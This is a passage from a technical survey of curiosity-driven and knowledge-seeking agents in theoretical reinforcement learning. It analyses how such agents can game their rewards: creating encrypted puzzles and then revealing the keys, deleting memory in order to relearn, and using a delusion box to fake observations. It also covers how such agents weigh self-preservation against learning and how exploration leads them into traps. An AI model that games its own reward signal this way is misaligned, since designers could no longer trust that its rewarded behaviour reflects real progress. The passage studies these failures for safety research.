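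But an agent can also create the improvement itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports Steve Rayhawk's objection to Schmidhuber's proposal. In Rayhawk's example, the agent uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who does not know the seed. The agent generates a sequence from a seed it has not seen, stores the sequence, and then looks up the seed. The sequence seems incompressible until the agent learns the seed. The agent can then replace the sequence with the seed and the generator's program, and it earns a reward for nearly the whole length of the sequence.

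The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised much the same objection when Schmidhuber presented his theory of curiosity, art and science at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent builds a machine that encrypts a regular stream of 0s and 1s with a random key and then reveals the key.

For example, suppose the seed has 20 bits and the sequence has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A compressor that cannot search through the million or so seeds has to store the sequence in full. Once it receives the seed, it saves 1,048,576 bits. The agent can then repeat this with a new sequence. The stored record grows by only about 20 bits per round, but the agent is rewarded for each fall in the record's length, with no penalty for the rise that came before.

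This is also close to the most reward that compression progress can give in the long run, which is about one bit for each one-bit observation. In each round, the agent observes 1,048,596 bits, including the seed, and receives more than 99.99% of that number as reward, so no scientific discovery could give it noticeably more per observation.

The trick depends on what the compressor can search and on whether computing time counts against it. The table gives the length of the sequence and the seed together, excluding the fixed length of the generator's program.

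| Compressor | Before it uses the seed | Afterwards | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot search the seeds | 1,048,596 bits | 20 bits | 1,048,576 bits |
| Can search them, time is free | about 20 bits | 20 bits | about 0 bits |
| Can search them, pays log₂ of the time | about 44 bits | 40 bits | about 4 bits |

In the second row, the compressor stores roughly the first 20 bits of the sequence, with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces them, so it never needs to see the seed. In the third row, that search takes about 20 × 2²⁰ steps, which counts as about 24 bits, while producing the sequence from a known seed takes about 2²⁰ steps, which counts as 20. Looks shows that when time is counted this way, the gain grows no faster than the logarithm of the seed's length.

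An ideal Bayesian agent is in the same position as the compressor in the second row. It gives some weight to every possible seed, so it can identify the right one from about 20 bits of the sequence and predict the rest without error. It then learns nothing when the seed appears. The whole puzzle counts as 20 bits of information, the same as seeing the seed directly, if the agent's candidates represent the seed as an unknown fact about the environment, but as zero bits if they represent it as a random draw from a known source.

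Rayhawk's objection therefore does not affect ideal agents, but Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents that cannot try every seed. A real cipher would use a much longer key and defeat much stronger learners in the same way.

Looks suggests weighting different data in advance, so that the agent earns nothing for compressing a pseudorandom sequence but something for compressing books or pictures of faces. He concedes that this is less elegant. If encrypted books also count as books, the agent can earn reward by encrypting its library and revealing the keys one by one, but if they count as noise, it has no reason to decipher a real message. A hidden test like Mittal and Gupta's would stop the trick more reliably, since knowing the seed doesn't help the model predict data that someone else chose.

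Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion but reports no reply from Schmidhuber. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider the related question of whether an agent can tell beforehand that some data will become more compressible with further effort. They consider three priors over bit strings. Under two of them, the probability of another breakthrough roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity searched since the last one. Under the third, the speed prior, which also penalizes long running times, the expected further progress is about zero, although they note that more realistic running times would soften this result.

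On its own, this result would lead an agent to lose interest in an encrypted sequence, which yields nothing until the key arrives. However, the result assumes that the data come from a fixed prior, under which strings with deeply hidden patterns are rare. An agent with an encryption machine can make as many such strings as it likes. After a few rounds, its controller can learn that a key always follows, just as it could learn to open Schmidhuber's red boxes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also describe the most interesting kind of object as one that, together with what the system has stored, allows a much shorter description of both, as a key to a stored ciphertext does.

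### Forgetting and relearning

An agent that cannot find anything new to learn might try to forget what it has already learned. If the reward is prediction error, forgetting can greatly increase the agent's total reward. In the example where the input is always 1, the agent normally receives less than 0.17 in total. If it could reset its model after every visit, it would receive 0.125 each time, or 12.5 in 100 visits.

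An agent rewarded for compression progress on its full history gains nothing by losing a pattern and finding it again, as long as it also receives the negative rewards. Suppose the compressor stops using the fact that the 64 stored bits repeat every eight. The description grows from 15 bits to 65, so the agent receives a reward of −50, and finding the period again gives it +50.

The agent can get around this by deleting the stored data as well. The formula compares two compressors on the same history, so there is no penalty for shortening the history. If the agent erases both the 64 bits and the rule, then watches the pattern for another 64 steps, it can receive the 50-bit reward again. Schmidhuber gives a rule that would prevent this: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" He thought the rule was realistic, and estimated that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold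 a lifetime of sensory input at about the data rate of a film. But an agent that controls its own storage would have an incentive to break the rule.

An ideal information-seeker has no such incentive. It judges every plan by its present beliefs, and since it already knows the pattern, it expects to learn nothing from seeing it again. This holds even if a later version of the agent, with its memory erased, would be surprised. The question hardly arises in the formal theory, because the agent's beliefs depend on its complete history and nothing can delete any part of that history. Real memories are less secure. Orseau told MIRI that he and Ring had also studied agents whose memory the environment can rewrite, and that such changes seem hard for an agent to notice. An agent that did not notice would count what it relearned as new.

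For a system that learns from the rewards it receives, the fall in entropy is again the safer measure, because forgetting then reduces the total reward by as much as relearning increases it. If the reward were instead the divergence between successive beliefs, the system would be rewarded for both forgetting and relearning.

### Utility on an inferred model

Bill Hibbard looked for a way to protect agents with other goals from the delusion box, since knowledge-seekers have such specialized utility functions. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates its utility from the hidden states z that the model considers likely:

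u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In his first example, the environment contains three bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, but with a 1% chance of being flipped. The agent observes s and v, but it can overwrite both observations with bits of its own choice. It never observes r. The agent also sets another bit, and gets a utility of 1 whenever that bit matches r.

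While the agent watches the environment, it always knows r, because r is the previous s. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict s, and the exceptions to the rule gradually make its predictions unreliable. After about 100 steps without looking, its guess is right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard uses this loss of accuracy to prove that the agent in this example will not use the delusion box.

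Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and goal-seeker are vulnerable because their utilities depend only on what they observe. Hibbard's utility function also depends on the agent's actions, so an agent that has overwritten its observations knows that they carry no information about r. This counts against Orseau's suspicion that only knowledge-seeking resists faking, at least for the delusion box.

Hibbard supports the approach with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The approach also requires the designer to know something about the environment, because the utility function has to refer to "the environment variable that the agent does not observe", or to a particular person's health, before the agent has learned a model that contains such a thing. If nothing in the model fits the description, or several things do, the utility function fails. The agent also needs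 a separate objective for the initial training period in which it learns the model, and that objective must not reward self-deception either.

The protection also depends on uncertainty, because the agent loses nothing by using the box if it can predict the hidden states without looking. Hibbard notes that it can do this when the environment is deterministic and it has learned an accurate model.

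The proposal would change little for KL-KSA, whose utility already depends on what the history implies about the environment. It could do harm if a designer rewarded certainty about the model's hidden states instead of information about the model's laws. In Hibbard's example, an agent rewarded for such certainty would keep watching the three bits because it can't influence them. If it could hold them all at 0, it would be certain of their values forever and have no reason to look.

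An inferred model also wouldn't stop an agent from setting itself puzzles. If the agent builds an encryption machine, the ciphertext and the key are real, the agent observes them accurately, and a correct model of the environment would include the machine. A bounded compressor would still save a million bits when the key appeared. The designer could make the calculation ignore anything the agent had built, but the agent could then look for ciphertexts made by others, and the designer would have to decide which of those were worth reading.

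## Choices that cannot be undone

Sometimes an agent must choose between two experiments because running one makes the other impossible. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, but this guarantee covers only actions the agent could still take from its present situation. If its first action destroyed an instrument, the agent may learn to predict the results of every action still available and yet know less than it could have known.

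### Converting one record into another

Viteri and colleagues therefore compare policies from the starting point. Suppose one agent follows policy π and another follows ρ in the same environment. A converter takes the first agent's history and produces an imitation of the second agent's. It may use random numbers and depend on the set of candidate environments, but not on which one is real. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if converters can reproduce the histories that ρ would have produced, with the right probabilities, in every candidate environment.

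The error of the best converter is

error = min_g max_ν D(g(π, ν), ρ(ν))

Here ρ(ν) is the probability distribution of the first n steps of ρ's history in environment ν, and g(π, ν) is the distribution of the imitations that converter g makes from the first t steps of π's history. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula uses each converter's error in the environment where it does worst. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every n, the error goes to zero as t grows, so π may take longer to collect the same evidence. It explores strictly better if, in addition, ρ does not explore at least as well as π.

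In the three-lever example, suppose one agent pulls the secret lever once and another pulls only the noise lever. A converter can turn the first agent's history into the second's with zero error by flipping its own coin. A converter working from the second agent's history sees only coin flips, which are equally likely whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, so it must output a 1 with the same probability p in both cases. Its error is p when the bit is 0 and 1 − p when the bit is 1, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. Noise therefore has no value under this criterion, because a converter can generate it without seeing any history.

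When a decision-maker chooses among options with payoffs between 0 and 1, using a converted record instead of a real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes. If the agent inspects, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays dark. If the agent plays, the machine doesn't show this, but its display stays on and responds to every button press with a random colour and a digit that depends on the button. In both modes, every second observation from then on shows whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows all these rules, so it can learn only about the delay.

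A converter can turn an inspector's history into a player's by copying the alarm observations and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse conversion fails because a player who has not heard the alarm has the same record whether it sounds later or never. The converter has to guess what inspection would have shown, and its worst-case error is 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and watching for longer afterwards does not reduce it.

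One could object that a player is almost never wrong in practice. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm a probability of 1/2 of never ringing, 1/4 of ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After 20 silent opportunities, the chance that it will still ring is below one in a million, so on average the player loses very little by guessing "never". The criterion is stricter because it requires reliable evidence in each environment separately, including the improbable ones where the alarm rings very late. Whether one wants this stricter criterion depends on how far one trusts these prior probabilities.

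The table gives each policy's expected total under four objectives with a discount factor of 0.9. The Square utility is the version that sums −ξ(o | ha) over steps. Empowerment, the reward for control over what happens next, is calculated one step ahead here, and the figures omit a starting amount that is the same for both policies.

| Objective | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | 2.68 bits | 8.01 bits |
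| Square utility | −8.91 | −6.34 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 4.74 bits |
| Information gain | 1.68 bits | 1.27 bits |

The Shannon and Square agents skip inspection for every discount factor below one because the display's random colours are hard to predict. An empowered agent skips it because pressing a button changes the digit on a live display but changes nothing on a dark one, and the agent cannot control the alarm in either mode.

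A count-based agent, which earns 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already seen N times, also prefers to play. If it inspects, at most two observations in its entire history differ from the standard blank one. This limits its total over 1,000 steps to about 65, while a player who keeps pressing the right button earns at least 85. Viteri and colleagues prove that no optimal policy inspects when the horizon is 64 steps or more. Over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy's total is infinite, so the objective cannot distinguish between them.

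Objectives that score the places an agent visits can fail in an even simpler setting. Suppose an agent must enter either the left or the right room and stay there forever. It can flip a coin to choose the room, or run a test that moves it left or right depending on an unknown bit. If the agent is rewarded for spreading its visits evenly, averaged over all the runs its policy could produce, it always flips the coin. The coin sends half the runs to each room, while the test would send every run to the same room, whatever the bit is. But the agent then never learns the bit, because the coin flip doesn't depend on it.

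### Two bits for every policy

Inspection has the higher information gain in the table, but only because it provides some of the information sooner. Under the stated prior, the delay has an entropy of 2 bits. An inspector learns one bit immediately and the other by listening, while a player learns both by listening.

| Information by this point | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 bit | 0 bits |
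| First alarm observation | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Second alarm observation | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Third alarm observation | 1.88 bits | 1.59 bits |
| Fifth alarm observation | 1.97 bits | 1.87 bits |
| Limit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The inspector has a higher total reward at every finite date, so an agent with a finite horizon or any discount factor below one always inspects. But the inspector's lead shrinks to zero over time. Over an infinite horizon without discounting, every policy earns exactly two bits in total, so an agent that maximises this total has no reason to inspect. The same is true of the Brier reward, for which every policy's total is 2/3.

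As the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the difference between inspecting and playing falls from 0.41 bits to 0.05 bits, but the optimal choice stays the same. The two options tie only when the factor equals one. A designer who wants a patient agent should therefore use a discount factor close to one rather than remove discounting entirely.

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour inspection here even without discounting. In the example with sixteen environments, however, they favour learning three bits one at a time over learning four at once. So none of the four belief-based rewards reliably selects the better policy in both examples without discounting, though the information and Brier rewards do with any discount factor below one.

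### Scores that reward every improvement

If there are finitely many candidates, each with positive prior weight, Viteri and colleagues' theorem about strictly convex scores applies. A policy that explores strictly better than another therefore has higher undiscounted information and Brier totals. So if some policy explores at least as well as every other, the optimal policies are exactly those that explore as well as it does.

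Because the list is finite, the average error limits the worst-case error. If the least likely candidate has a weight of 1%, a converter with an average error of 0.1% has an error of at most 10% in any environment. As the average error goes to zero, so does the worst-case error. But the alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller weights, so the average error can go to zero while the worst-case error stays at 1/2.

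Some infinite classes are also safe, roughly those in which the limit of any convergent sequence of candidates is also a candidate with positive weight. The alarm class fails this condition. Environments with later and later alarms approach one in which inspection reveals a promise of an alarm that never comes, and that environment is not in the class. If the designer gave it any positive weight and kept the prior's entropy finite, inspection would again yield the higher undiscounted information total, because without inspecting, a player could never tell whether a false promise had been made or none at all.

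For classes without this protection, Viteri and colleagues build a score from the conversion errors themselves. They show that a countable list of finite test plans is enough to detect every difference between policies. Let ℓⱼ(π) be the error that remains in reproducing the j-th plan however long an agent following π collects data, and let the positive weights wⱼ sum to one. The score is

J(π) = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼ · ℓⱼ(π)

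For any class of environments with finitely many actions and observations, it lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for one policy than for another whenever the first explores strictly better. In the alarm environment, the policies that maximise it are exactly those that are certain to inspect.

This shows that a suitable objective exists, but calculating it may be impossible. Suppose an agent can either wait or reveal a hidden bit. One policy is to run a computer program one step at a time while waiting, and to reveal the bit if the program stops. If the program stops, this policy eventually collects the same evidence as revealing the bit at once, so it must get the same score. Otherwise, it gets the lower score of a policy that always waits. An algorithm that could accurately calculate every policy's score could therefore determine which programs stop, which no algorithm can do. In this example,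 the best policy is still obviously to reveal the bit at the start.

### When no policy can learn everything

In some environments, every choice gives up evidence that another choice would have provided. Viteri and colleagues describe four environments, one for each combination of two bits. The agent's first action reads one of the bits, and all later observations are zero. If a policy reads the first bit with probability s, its error in reproducing a reading of the first bit is

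(1 − s)/2

and its error for the second bit is s/2. Reading the first bit more often lowers one error and raises the other. No policy is strictly better than any other, and none brings both errors to zero.

An objective can still rank the two bits, but the ranking then depends on something other than the quality of exploration. With equal weights on the four environments, reading either bit gives one bit of information, so KL-KSA is indifferent. If the agent is already 90% sure of the first bit, reading it gives only 0.47 bits in expectation, so KL-KSA reads the second. The score J would rank the bits by the weights that the designer gave to the test plans. The information reward measures how uncertain a fact is, and J can also reflect how much the designer cares about it, but under either objective the agent cannot recover the bit it gave up.

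### What the planning study adds

Viteri and colleagues also compared objectives on 22 small classes of environments. Each class contained four or eight candidate environments with two actions and two observations. Some classes offered noisy readings of two bits, including versions in which the first action permanently fixed which bit the agent could observe. Others had randomly generated rules. For each objective, they computed an optimal three-step policy from the known rules, without any training.

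One of the new objectives minimised the average conversion error over all 128 deterministic three-step plans. Such a plan specifies one action at the start, one for each of the two possible first observations and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations, which gives 2⁷ plans. The test used the hardest of the 32,768 deterministic four-step plans, none of which the objective included. The objective's error was lower than the Brier reward's in 18 classes, equal in two and higher in two.

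This support is weaker than it appears from the count. The test measures the same kind of error that the new objective minimises, so we should expect that objective to have an advantage over the Brier reward. When the researchers instead minimised the largest error, while requiring at least as much Brier reward as the averaging policy had earned, the resulting policy beat the averaging policy in 15 classes, tied in one and lost in six. They also formed 88 pairs, matching a policy from one of the new objectives with one based on the Brier reward, and tried to convert each policy's record into the other's. Neither conversion worked in 84 pairs and both worked in the other four, so by the researchers' criterion neither policy explored strictly better in any pair.

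An earlier benchmark was less favourable to the new objective. It covered ten classes, used an objective based on only sixteen plans, and scored each record by how well it let someone answer yes-or-no questions about the environment. The new objective tied with the Brier reward in five classes and lost in the other five, so it failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. They designed the controls and presentation of the 22-class study after looking at its cases, and they do not claim that the new objective is better in general.

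The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Its authors disclose that AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, contributed to the proofs, experimental design and code. AI also generated the accompanying proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The authors note that this check does not show that a formula matches the objective another researcher proposed. A reader can check the short calculations for the alarm and the two-bit example by hand, but the general theorems and the planning study deserve more caution until others have reproduced them.

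### Traps

In the two-bit example, the agent loses one experiment whatever it does. A trap is worse because it ends all further learning. According to Orseau and colleagues, KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This seems to follow from its value function. If no observation in the trap could distinguish the remaining candidates, the agent expects to gain no information there, so it prefers any course of action that it expects to yield more information elsewhere.

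This protection does not extend to the Shannon agent. It might deliberately seal itself in a room with a television showing static, because the static would surprise it forever, even though the agent would learn nothing from it.

The protection is also limited for KL-KSA, because entering a trap can itself be informative. Suppose jumping into a pit would give the agent 3 bits of information about the bottom but prevent it from ever learning anything again. Safe experiments outside the pit yield 1 bit per step for ten steps. Without discounting, the agent completes all ten experiments before jumping, because this order yields 13 bits instead of 3. It then jumps because it has nothing else to learn and no other reason to stay out.

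With discounting, the agent may jump sooner. Let i be the information from the pit, g the information from the next safe experiment and β the discount factor. Doing the safe experiment first earns g but delays i by one step, which costs (1 − β) · i. If the safe experiments yield less and less, the agent should jump as soon as

g < (1 − β) · i

With i = 3 and β = 0.9, the agent jumps when a safe step yields less than 0.3 bits. In the example, the first ten safe steps yield 1 bit each and later ones yield nothing, so the agent takes all ten before jumping. With β below 2/3, it jumps immediately, gaining 3 bits but forgoing the 10 from the safe steps.

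A larger class of environments would not change this by itself. An agent that always has something left to check can keep collecting safe information, but with a finite-entropy prior, the amount it gains per step must eventually become very small. If the agent can learn what is at the bottom of the pit only by entering it, the 3 bits remain available the whole time. KL-KSA therefore tends to postpone entering informative traps rather than avoid them permanently.

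The agent also judges traps by its own beliefs. If it thinks a door has a 1% chance of locking behind it and a 99% chance of leading to a large library, it will probably open the door, and it will be trapped if the door locks. The information reward does not make the agent more careful about this mistake than about one it could correct.

### The knowledge-seeker that can die

Ring and Orseau model death as a change to the agent's program. In their setting, the environment contains the agent's code and can read and rewrite it. An outside computer then runs whatever code the environment returns. An agent whose code has changed may no longer pursue its original goal or choose its actions intelligently.

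For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It learns about its surroundings only as far as this helps it stay intact. They argue that it stops exploring in some environments. If an action deletes its code for one step, the agent eventually decides never to try that action again, so it would not notice if the action later became harmless.

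A reward-seeker with a delusion box can end up behaving this way, because once the box supplies its reward, the agent only has to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau show this in a simplified case where the agent fully knows the environment, its code can change only into that of a simpleton that always does the same thing, and the box leaves the agent's other observations usable.

They argue that the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent, using in its place a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent also has a reason to survive if damage would leave it with only predictable input. But survival is not enough, because an agent that hides in a safe place where nothing happens is never surprised and so gets no utility.

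The argument establishes that the two goals differ, but it does not show how much danger a knowledge-seeker would accept. Ring and Orseau write only that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". A simple calculation gives a better idea for KL-KSA. Suppose an experiment would teach the agent i bits but has a probability p of destroying it just after it sees the result. If it survived, it could expect to learn R more bits from other sources. Without discounting, running the experiment now is better than never running it if

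i + (1 − p) · R > R, or i > p · R

If a knowledge-seeking agent has 20 bits left to learn and faces a 1% risk of destruction, it should accept the risk for any gain over 0.2 bits. A survival agent would refuse unless the knowledge helped it survive longer. The knowledge-seeker is cautious only to protect its future learning, so it accepts higher risks for less information as R, the amount left to learn, falls. When R reaches zero, it would accept certain destruction for the smallest positive gain.

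### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who proposed Inq, later showed that its guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality has a serious drawback. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under one assumption about the real environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal for reward in every computable environment will with probability 1 be either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that destruction becomes inaccessible to it.

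The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The proof resembles the earlier argument about a lever that starts giving reward just after the agent's last test. Suppose an agent tries some sequence of actions a few times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. In a second environment, where one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever, the agent would have the same history and keep missing that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every sequence it keeps getting the opportunity to try infinitely often. Without No Heaven, this argument could fail, because an agent already getting near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by never making another attempt.

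Some of these sequences may be dangerous. If a recurring opportunity gives at least a probability ε of destruction each time the agent takes it, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival goes to zero over further attempts unless such opportunities stop occurring. The argument holds for any definition of destruction because it applies to every event that the agent could keep bringing about. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about opportunities that make up a lasting share of the agent's life.

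A designer could try to avoid this result by violating the No Heaven assumption, promising the agent near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues answer that an agent that recognised this promise could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy. They add that Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent try everything even if the assumption is false, so the result still applies to them.

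The word "incapacitated" covers harmless cases as well as bad ones. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a capable agent in the real world, which could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. But their definition counts an agent as incapacitated unless it has opportunities with at least some fixed probability of destruction. If the environment became steadily safer and the danger of every available action shrank toward zero, the agent would count as incapacitated without having lost anything useful.

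The theorem also gives no timetable. Inq rarely completes long expeditions and explores less often as it learns, so a dangerous sequence of a hundred steps might not occur within any realistic lifetime. The result is most worrying for dangers that take only one or two steps, because the agent reaches those early.

The theorem also does not cover a pure knowledge-seeker such as KL-KSA. The proof relies on a possible large reward at the next attempt, and KL-KSA does not value reward. If its prior has finite entropy, it eventually expects negligible information from repeating an experiment, so it need not repeat every dangerous sequence forever. KL-KSA is therefore less reckless in this respect, but it may still take a fatal action once if the action is informative enough.

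Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard for a dangerous environment. They point out that an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible, as many do, may fail catastrophically where that assumption is false. Their result also makes AIXI's failure to keep exploring look less like a flaw, and they call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that another test is not worth the risk.

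As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor chose its actions for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Expected information gain therefore affects when Mentee explores, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions. Inq uses a very similar calculation, but estimates what it would learn by following a knowledge-seeker's plan instead of the mentor's policy.

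If both priors have finite entropy and include the truth, and the agent's horizon is bounded, the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero and Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof uses the same limit on total information as the proof for Inq.

The researchers tested Mentee in Aslanides's maze software on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help on about 7% of its steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

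Mentee's lead over those agents is unsurprising, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee also did better than its mentor while getting little help from it, which is more informative. But the mentor makes only the exploratory steps safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly from what it has seen and walk into a trap the mentor would have avoided.
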